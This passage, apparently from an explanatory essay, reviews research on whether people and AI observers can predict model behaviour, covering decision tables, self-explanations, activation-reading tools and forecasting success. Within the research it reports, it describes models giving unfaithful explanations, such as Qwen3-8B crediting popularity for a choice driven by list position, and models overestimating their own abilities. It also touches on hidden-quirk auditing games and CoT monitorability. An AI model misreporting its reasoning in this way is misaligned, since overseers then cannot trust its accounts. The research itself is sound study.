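The original formula corresponds to what Huysmans and colleagues call an oblique rule, because it combines two inputs in one condition. According to Muggleton and colleagues, people who used decision tables in this experiment were more accurate, faster and more confident than people who used the alternatives, and they preferred the tables. However, tables can become large. This one has 12 cells, but a full table for ten yes-or-no inputs would need 1,024.

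Muggleton and colleagues also describe a comparison by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec of two ways to arrange if-then rules. In a decision list, each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do, while in a decision set, each rule applies independently. People described a category in their own words about three times as accurately when they had a decision set as when they had a decision list.

### Treating models as test questions

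Averages like these hide differences between people and between cases. School examiners have the same problem, since a pupil may score 60% because she is able or because the questions are easy. They separate the two with item response theory, which gives each person an ability and each question an easiness. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, applied this method to interpretability. In simplified form, their model is:

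log-odds of a correct answer = person's ability + question's easiness + effect of the explanation and other factors

A total of 0 gives a 50% chance of a correct answer. If a question is easier by 0.59, the chance rises to about 64%.

In one experiment, 796 people each compared ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. The researchers had trained one model in each pair on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both in New York, where the Los Angeles model did worse. Participants saw bar charts of the features that most influenced each model's predictions and had to choose the more accurate model. Some charts came from two kinds of linear model (ridge and lasso regression), and others from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features. A control group saw bars of random length.

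| Explanation | Correct with 19 numerical features | Correct with eight more, mostly categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The placebo should have produced about 50% in both columns. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people shown the useless bars simply chose the model with the smaller error on the example they saw. That choice was right in six of the ten comparisons in the second column. If so, SHAP's advantage there was about nine percentage points rather than nearly twenty. Ridge regression did best in the first column and worst in the second, so neither the simple models nor SHAP was reliably better.

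The ten example comparisons varied in easiness, with a standard deviation of at least 0.59, which is larger than nearly all the estimated effects of the explanations and other factors. A researcher who tested explanations on two or three examples could easily credit an explanation for results that were due to easy examples.

Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features in the chart affected people's choices. They see this as a reason to doubt that predicting a model is a good proxy for interpretability. The result is consistent with the apartment experiments, where having fewer features made a visible model easier to predict but had little effect on people's own estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat the latent quantity as a property of the model, while Dinu and colleagues estimate an ability of the person. The item response formula can include both, because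 whether an answer is correct depends on the person and on what they are shown.

### Small models, easy tasks and untrained readers

All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that cause concern. The apartment "black box" was a linear model, although participants had no reason to think so. Using a linear model kept the comparison fair, because a more complicated model might also have made better predictions. It also means that a lender cannot learn from these experiments whether to replace an accurate network with a simpler but less accurate formula.

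Because the models are small, people's failures are more informative than their successes. Slack and colleagues describe their tasks as a lower bound: a model that people cannot work through on paper should not count as interpretable, but one they can work through may still fail in other ways. If people struggle with three neurons and a worksheet, they will not follow millions of neurons by hand. But success with a two-feature formula is little evidence that people could follow one with forty features.

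Most participants were members of the public who did the task once for a small fixed fee. They resemble loan applicants more than loan officers, who would use the same model every day and might learn its weaknesses. But experience does not guarantee good judgement. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted two interpretability tools too much and misused them. The most favourable result, from Muggleton and colleagues, came from students trained in logic who read a short, correct program in a notation that an ordinary applicant might not have understood.

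## Do explanations make language models easier to predict?

A worksheet like those in the experiments by Slack and colleagues would be useless for a language model. Qwen3-8B, which is small by current standards, has about eight billion weights and uses nearly all of them to produce each word or piece of a word. This requires roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions, which would take a person about 500 years at one per second.

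Researchers therefore show an observer a question, the model's answer and an explanation of that answer, instead of the calculation behind it. They then alter the question and ask the observer to predict the model's new answer. Counterfactual simulatability measures how accurate these predictions are.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model. The model rejects an applicant and writes that the reason was her two missed payments. An observer who believes this explanation should predict that the model would approve her if she had missed no payments, but would still reject her if only her address were different. The lender can check both predictions by running the model again on the changed applications.

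### Convincing explanations and useful ones

In an early study, *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's behavior and found a clear benefit in very few cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to explanations that language models write for their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. An explanation is *precise* if such expectations match the model's actual answers, and *general* if it lets the reader form expectations about many other questions. They found that explanations by GPT-4 and other models of the time had low precision, and that more plausible explanations were no more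 precise. They warned that training models to write explanations people approve of may not be enough to fix this.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Precision doesn't measure how much an explanation contributes, because the observer might have predicted the answer equally well without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have each observer make one prediction without the explanation and one with it. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

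NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer correctly predicts 70 of 100 altered cases without explanations and 79 with them, the NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30. The explanations reduced the observer's errors from 30 to 21, or by 30%. An NSG of 1 means that the observer predicted every case correctly with explanations, and a negative NSG means that the observer did better without them.

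A rise in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.965 also gives an NSG of 0.30, although it removes only three errors in 200 cases. When observers are already very accurate, a few lucky guesses can change the score a lot.

### Eighteen models explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues gave 18 language models yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. They paired questions with similar ones from the same dataset to get 7,000 altered cases. Except in one dataset of moral dilemmas, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age.

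They kept the changes small because a larger change can test something the explanation never covered. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. That explanation doesn't help a reader predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, since that depends on what the model has learned about dollar bills. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest that the test is better suited to tasks that need a skill than to tasks that need knowledge.

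The observers were five other language models, not people. Explanations from all 18 models helped them predict, with NSGs of 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, the observers' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, an NSG of 35%. Larger Qwen 3 models scored better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

No explanation could have brought the NSG to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that two of the models could score at most 78% and 91%. These models scored 36% and 35%, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall.

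Some of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to assume that an altered question would get a different answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change between 17% and 39% of the time without the explanation, and between 12% and 20% with it. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 percentage points in overall accuracy, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

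Results also varied widely between tasks. The average NSG was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where one model, Gemma 3 12B, scored −30%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Both choices killed the men, so the victims' sex predicted the model's choice better than the stated principle did.

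Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The measure is an imperfect gauge of harm because some observers might have been wrong without the explanation too. In the income task, these failures were more common when the altered detail was education or occupation, but not when it was race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think the failures came mostly from the models' trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, not from hidden social bias.

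### Do models know something about themselves?

An explanation might help an observer simply because it is a sensible argument for the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family:

| Family | Own explanations | Another family's explanations | Difference in points |
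|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Models' own explanations consistently helped observers more than another model's did, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack. The advantage is small, though, since explanations from models with no access to the original model's workings produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the gain therefore came from information that any capable model could have supplied after seeing the question and the answer.

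### People gain less than model judges

The observers in Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included 28 people. The questions were general-knowledge puzzles with yes-or-no answers, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Hong and Roth altered each question in seven ways:

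| Alteration | Illustration | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add context | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?" | 76% | 82% |
| Replace a term | A cheetah races a sports car instead of a car | 76% | 80% |
| Change an assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Change a quantity | "Do some birds fly?" instead of "all birds" | 82% | 84% |
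| Rewrite by GPT-4 | – | 46% | 47% |
| Rewrite by Llama-3.3 | – | 58% | 58% |
| Rewrite by GPT-3.5 | – | 56% | 54% |

With explanations, the overall accuracy of participants' predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%, or around 15 more correct answers in 700. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their small sample makes small effects hard to detect. Participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

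The choice of alteration affected the results more than the explanations did. People given an explanation were right 84% of the time when quantities were changed, but only 40% when assumptions were changed, which is below the 50% expected from a coin flip. A researcher who used only questions rewritten by language models would have concluded that the explanations were useless, while one who only added context would have found a modest benefit.

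Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, on a larger set of explanations. On average, explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain may have come from the judges answering more often, since they could decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, a model judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%. A large gain for a model judge is therefore weak evidence that a loan officer would benefit.

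Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that participants could apply to the new question. But an explanation could mislead them with a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

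### Highlighted sentences and written reasoning

Explanations can also come from feature attribution methods, which identify the parts of an input that most influenced the output. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) did this by altering parts of the input and observing what changed. They turned the results into sentences and compared them with explanations that the models wrote themselves.

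Three models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage. The table shows the range of gains for the three models, in percentage points of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
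| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Single words were nearly useless because they gave too little context. Rewording the explanations also removed most of their benefit, although it made them more fluent.

Step-by-step reasoning did best, mainly because much of it concerned the passage and so helped the judge predict any model that had read the passage, not only the model that produced the reasoning. Using Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models gave an average gain of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for predicting Llama itself. In one case, the reasoning noted that the passage described an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the judge correctly predicted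 that the model would decline to answer a question about when the Eastern office was founded.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning depends on the task. In an earlier study, Hong and Roth found no clear difference between reasoning and later justifications. Mayne and colleagues found that the short explanations Qwen 3 models gave users were more useful than the models' reasoning, which was more than five times as long.

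### Looking inside the model

If models' own accounts are unreliable, an observer might do better with tools that read activations, the values inside a network as it runs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three such tools on unexpected behaviour by language models. Their pipeline, CHIVE, finds this behaviour and investigates it in four steps:

1. *Sample.* The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
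2. *Screen.* Another language model reads the answers and flags surprising behaviour.
3. *Investigate.* An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit, it runs the target model again and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It usually described the range of numbers wrongly, as if "max" were the upper limit. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the number of answers with this error fell from 26 of 30 to one. Gemma apparently relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

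Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible because the agent had thought each edit worth trying.

An AI predictor then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It did this once with only the transcript and once with each tool. The predictor could question the tool up to five times, but could not edit the prompt or change the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5:

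| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini considerably worse at predicting. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, including when it wrote out its reasoning first. Karvonen and colleagues also found no benefit when they varied the number of questions the predictor could ask and how much of the transcript a tool covered, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings. The tools still didn't help when they repeated the test on all 4,433 Gemma claims, including those they had filtered out for being vague or hard to reproduce.

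The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, changed Opus's answer on 10% to 16% of claims. Most of these changes were towards "this edit will have no effect", which improved accuracy on false claims and reduced it on true ones. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

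In another case, Gemma looked up the streamer "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, although the user had named no one. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. When given only the transcript, the predictor had traced the name to that default.

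### Why specially trained models gave better results

The same kinds of tools had succeeded in earlier tests called auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word, and an auditor tries to discover it. The secret word shows up in the activations but not in the prompt, so the auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. In the randomNum case, the cause was in the prompt. The predictor had to work out which of the prompt's many details mattered, and the tools rarely helped with that.

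Karvonen and colleagues describe several limits to their result. They tested only tools that read activations, and the missing information might be in the network's weights or need better tools to extract. The highest score a predictor could achieve without running the experiments is also unknown. The test covers only behaviour that someone can explain by editing a prompt, and for such behaviour running the edit is more reliable than any tool. People most need these tools when no such check exists, for example to learn whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier problem as a bad sign for the harder one, though not as proof.

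They also tested the target models' own explanations, and five AI observers did no better with them than with the transcript alone. Mayne and colleagues, in contrast, found that explanations helped. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may account for the difference, since a yes-or-no judgement about a short list of facts is easier to explain than a strange mistake in a long conversation. If so, a model's explanation of an ordinary refusal would be more useful to the lender than its explanation of a bizarre one.

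Training the models to write better explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Training the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour worked better, and made them about as good as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. However, a different model trained on the same examples did just as well, so this experiment gave no evidence that the models had special access to their own workings.

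### Is prediction a fair test of faithfulness?

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which uses NSG to assess models' written reasoning, argues for testing faithfulness through behaviour because nobody can directly observe the internal computation that an explanation is supposed to match. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

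This principle works well for exposing false explanations. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Its popularity had not changed, so popularity could not have been the main reason for the choice.

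A successful prediction is much weaker evidence. Like the loan officers who predicted a network from a card, observers may be right about the decisions but wrong about whether missed payments or addresses cause them. The swapped explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiment raise the same problem. They came from models that had no access to how the original model reached its answer, yet they were nearly as useful as its own explanations. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing altered cases that separate the possible causes, such as an applicant with no missed payments but a bad address.

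A faithful explanation can also score badly if it repeats something the observer had already worked out or concerns a detail the researchers did not alter. NSG therefore depends on the observer and the altered cases as well as the explanation.

Model observers create a further problem because they may solve the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that identifies people's occupations from their biographies. The classifiers were wrong in half of the test cases, so an observer that always solved the task correctly would score 50%. On several datasets, observers scored above 70% without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifiers' outputs, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding explanations changed their predictions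 only slightly.

One remedy is to replace "surgeon" and "dentist" with "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that observers have to learn from the explanations. When Poché and colleagues did this, an explanation that only revealed which occupation each number stood for beat all the real methods they tested, although it contained nothing about how the classifier made its decisions. The researchers recommend including this kind of explanation in every such test, using more cases where the classifier is wrong, and comparing several observers.

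An explanation can also score well by claiming little. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) scores explanations by whether the behaviour they imply occurs, and acknowledges that an explanation with a few simple claims may face an easier test than one that describes a broad policy. For example, "I refuse applicants who have missed a hundred payments" is probably always right about the cases it covers, but it doesn't help an ordinary borrower predict a decision. Chen and colleagues therefore measured generality as well as precision.

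All these tests concern models with no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues do not settle whether explanations would be as useful if a model were trying to hide its reasoning, and they warn that a good average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, so a lender choosing between their models would struggle to tell whose explanations to trust.

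## When is an algorithm's behaviour predictable?

An observer can often predict a model's behaviour without any explanation of its answers. A lender that has checked a language model's work on ten thousand loan applications may be able to use that record alone to forecast how well the model will handle the next one. The forecast's accuracy depends on what the lender wants to predict, what it knows and how far ahead it is looking.

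A claim that an algorithm is predictable needs to specify what is being predicted, who is predicting it and how far ahead. For example, a borrower who has read a lender's scoring rule can predict today's decision on her own application, but not next year's, because the lender may have retrained the model by then. The lender's managers might predict next month's refusal rate to within a percentage point without knowing which applicants the model will refuse.

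Predictability also differs from reliability. In *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) collected definitions for the concerns that an expert panel had raised about autonomous systems. They summarise predictability as the question "what will the system do?" and point out that failure can be predictable. For example, a clock that loses exactly ten minutes a day is unreliable, but its owner can work out the correct time.

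### Predicting the result but not the moves

In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that its programmers could not have written down a good move for every position, because there are far too many positions. A program that contained only its programmers' ideas of a good move would also have played no better than they did. To build a program that played better than they did, the programmers had to give up predicting its moves, but they still had good reason to expect that those moves would lead towards a win.

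Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that a weaker chess player cannot always predict Deep Blue's next move, because anyone who could would play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. It then describes a second, imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of the program's moves, its opponent writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue would be to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks one at random with those probabilities. She is exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet she expects to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. This is because a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue is probably a good move she missed.

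Arbital makes an exception for very simple games. A person can learn the best reply to every move in noughts and crosses, so even perfect play does not have to surprise them.

Being able to predict only a system's overall results helps its owner more than the people it makes decisions about. A bank may be justifiably confident that its network will reduce losses from default, but this does not help a borrower decide whether to apply. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be impossible to predict the particular actions of a future general-purpose AI, apart from their safety, even if its programmers do everything right. If such a system decided on loans, its owners could know that it was safe, but borrowers still could not plan around its decisions.

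### Predicting success instead of outputs

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes predicting "validity indicators", which are measurable results such as whether an output is correct or safe. Often nobody wants to predict the output itself. For example, a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants something original, but also wants to know in advance that the speech will not offend its customers.

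The paper illustrates this with six self-driving cars, A to F, each with an average performance of 62.5%. A forecaster can predict car A's performance well from how winding the road is, and car B's from how foggy it is. Predicting the performance of cars C and D requires both facts. The failures of E and F have no pattern that a simple formula could capture, and perhaps no pattern at all. A passenger who knows the road can use that knowledge to decide whether to get into car A, but it doesn't help her decide about car F.

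Predicting where a model will fail can be much harder than predicting what it will do. If a lender approves every applicant, its decisions are perfectly predictable. But predicting which approvals will be mistakes means predicting which borrowers will default, which is the problem the lender's rule should have solved.

### Measuring predictability

One way to measure an algorithm's predictability is to ask a forecaster, before each attempt, for the probability that the algorithm will succeed. The Brier score measures the accuracy of these forecasts as the average squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

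Suppose two self-driving systems each complete 80% of their trips. One fails whenever there is fog and never otherwise, while the other fails at random. For the fog-prone system, a forecaster who can see the weather gives a probability of 0 in fog and 1 in clear weather. She is always right, so her score is 0. For the other system the weather doesn't help, and her best forecast is 0.8 every time:

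0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

(Forecasting certain success every time would score 0.2.) The result also depends on the forecaster:

| Forecaster | System that fails only in fog | System that fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Can see the weather | 0 | 0.16 |
| Cannot see the weather | 0.16 | 0.16 |

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest average score that any forecaster from a chosen group can achieve, where lower scores mean better predictions. The choice of group limits the data, computing power or other resources that the forecasters can use. A system can therefore become more predictable without changing, if someone finds a pattern that earlier forecasters missed.

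We need to consider predictability alongside performance, because a low score isn't always good. A system that fails on every trip scores 0 because anyone can forecast its failures perfectly. One that fails at random on 1% of trips scores about 0.01 because it rarely fails. Predictability is valuable mainly because it lets people choose when to use a system. The operator of the fog-prone cars can keep them in the garage on foggy days and complete all trips on other days, while the other operator's cars will still fail on a fifth of all trips.

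Real systems fall between these extremes. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs had to find their way to a reward, Burnell and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting whether a program would succeed:

| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (success every time) | 0.453 |
| The average success rate of all programs | 0.248 |
| Each program's own success rate | 0.176 |
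| The program and three facts about the task | 0.154 |
| The program and all recorded facts about the task | 0.148 |

The size of the reward, its distance and its position helped predict whether a program would succeed, but knowing which program was competing helped more. One program, Sparklemotion, succeeded more often than another, Juohmaru, but was much harder to predict, so a user who needed to know when to rely on a program might reasonably choose Juohmaru.

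### Forecasting one question at a time

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, usually report an average. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark does not help predict how it will do on a particular question, even one known to be very easy. An assessor is a separate model that learns from past results to make such predictions. In an early experiment, researchers used one to screen data-formatting tasks for four versions of GPT-3. By rejecting tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1%, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

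Zhou and colleagues wanted an assessor that would also work on unfamiliar tasks. Their method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A language model assigns the ratings using written rubrics. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing is easier on multiple-choice questions.

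A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a question requires level 4 in logical reasoning and the model's ability is only 2, the model will probably fail, and the mismatch suggests why.

The team ran 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and trained an assessor for each model on the questions' ratings. They used the same ranking measure as Karvonen and colleagues to score how well each assessor separated the questions its model got right from those it got wrong. The average score was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Predicting the model's average accuracy for every question would score 0.5. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but much worse on new benchmarks. It also took 300 hours to train for each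 model, compared with four seconds for the assessor that used the ratings.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarises the version published in *Nature*, reports that forecasts of how models such as GPT-4o would do on new tasks were about 88% accurate. In the 2025 paper, the ranking score for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, so the 88% may be a ranking score rather than the share of correct forecasts. The difference matters because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always forecasting success would have been right that often.

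On new benchmarks, the scores fell most for models that reason step by step. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to having too few questions hard enough for the best models to get wrong. That problem is probably worse for current models, which are much stronger than the ones they tested.

### Can models forecast their own success?

Asking a model how well it will perform gives poor predictions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks it would solve. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also an unreliable guide to their performance.

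Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, compared several kinds of self-assessment across 12 models and 38 tasks. They found that models' ratings of effort and ability generally predicted failure at least as well as their stated confidence. In *SciPredict* (2026), where models had to predict the results of scientific experiments, experts' ratings of difficulty and feasibility tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

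A model's activations may contain more information about its behaviour than its answers about itself do. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes linear probes that predicted success on mathematics and programming questions from a weighted sum of the model's activations, taken before it had written anything. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from tools that read activations, but they were trying to predict how an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, not whether an answer would be right.

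Developers could also train a model to forecast its own success, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns that this may improve the model's forecasts while making its answers worse. A model that failed at everything could forecast perfectly by always predicting failure. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures problem-solving again after this training.

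### What people infer from one good answer

Most users have no assessor, so they try a model on a few questions and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, then revised their estimates. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral philosophy.

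People did not change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to have an effect. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. It scored 0.81 on the same ranking measure, so people's generalisations are themselves fairly predictable.

Vafa and colleagues use an imaginary example to explain why these generalisations matter. Two models can answer every arithmetic question. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might correctly use the weaker model only for arithmetic, but wrongly trust the stronger one with all three subjects. If she asks the stronger model equal numbers of questions on each subject, it will get two-thirds of them right, while the weaker model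 will get all her arithmetic questions right.

The study used BERT to predict what people would expect of eight models, then compared those predictions with the models' answers. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. For users who wanted to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last, because the measure then gave much more weight to unexpected mistakes. The differences at the 99% level were small (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model), and all eight models are now old. Real users also see more than one answer before they decide what to trust.

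People may make these errors partly because they expect models to resemble people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. On average, their predictions were much closer to the choices people made than to GPT-4o's. A person who has learned multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, so someone who expects models to resemble people would make the mistake in the imaginary example.

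### Random sampling and changes in wording

Language models usually choose each word at random from several likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of attempts, the best possible forecast, 70%, has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. Users can often turn off this random choice, although small numerical differences between runs may remain.

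Wording is another source of uncertainty. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a small change in phrasing, length or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. In the experiments in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), minor changes to questions about everyday reasoning often made both people and language models fail. In principle, a forecaster could learn to predict how a given model responds to each wording, unlike the outcome of a random draw.

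### Equally accurate models that disagree

Retraining can change a person's result even if the new model is just as accurate as the old one. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, illustrate this with 100 people who differ in two yes-or-no features. The correct prediction is "yes" for those who have exactly one of the features and "no" for everyone else. No linear model can get all of them right, and these four tie for the best:

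| Group (25 people each) | Correct | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| Second feature only | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| First feature only | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Both features | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |

Each model is wrong about one group (in bold), so all four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree about 50 people. Marx and colleagues define *discrepancy* as the largest share of predictions that could change if we replaced the current model with one competitor. *Ambiguity* is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competitor. In this example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

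Marx and colleagues studied ProPublica's data on COMPAS, a tool used in American courts. They found a linear model that was 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the models at least this accurate was used. Marx and colleagues think those people should have a say in which model is used and be able to contest its predictions.

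The more accurate two models are, the fewer people they can disagree about. When there are only two possible predictions, two models can disagree about someone only if one of them is wrong. If the best model is wrong about 10% of people and its competitor about 11%, the models can disagree about at most 21%.

Neural networks can disagree only because their random starting weights differ. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Nearly all the networks in each group were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. Yet the share of images on which the 50 networks were not unanimous ranged from 1.2% for blood cell images to 50% for breast ultrasound. An image counts towards this share even if only one network differs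 from the rest, so any two networks would disagree less often.

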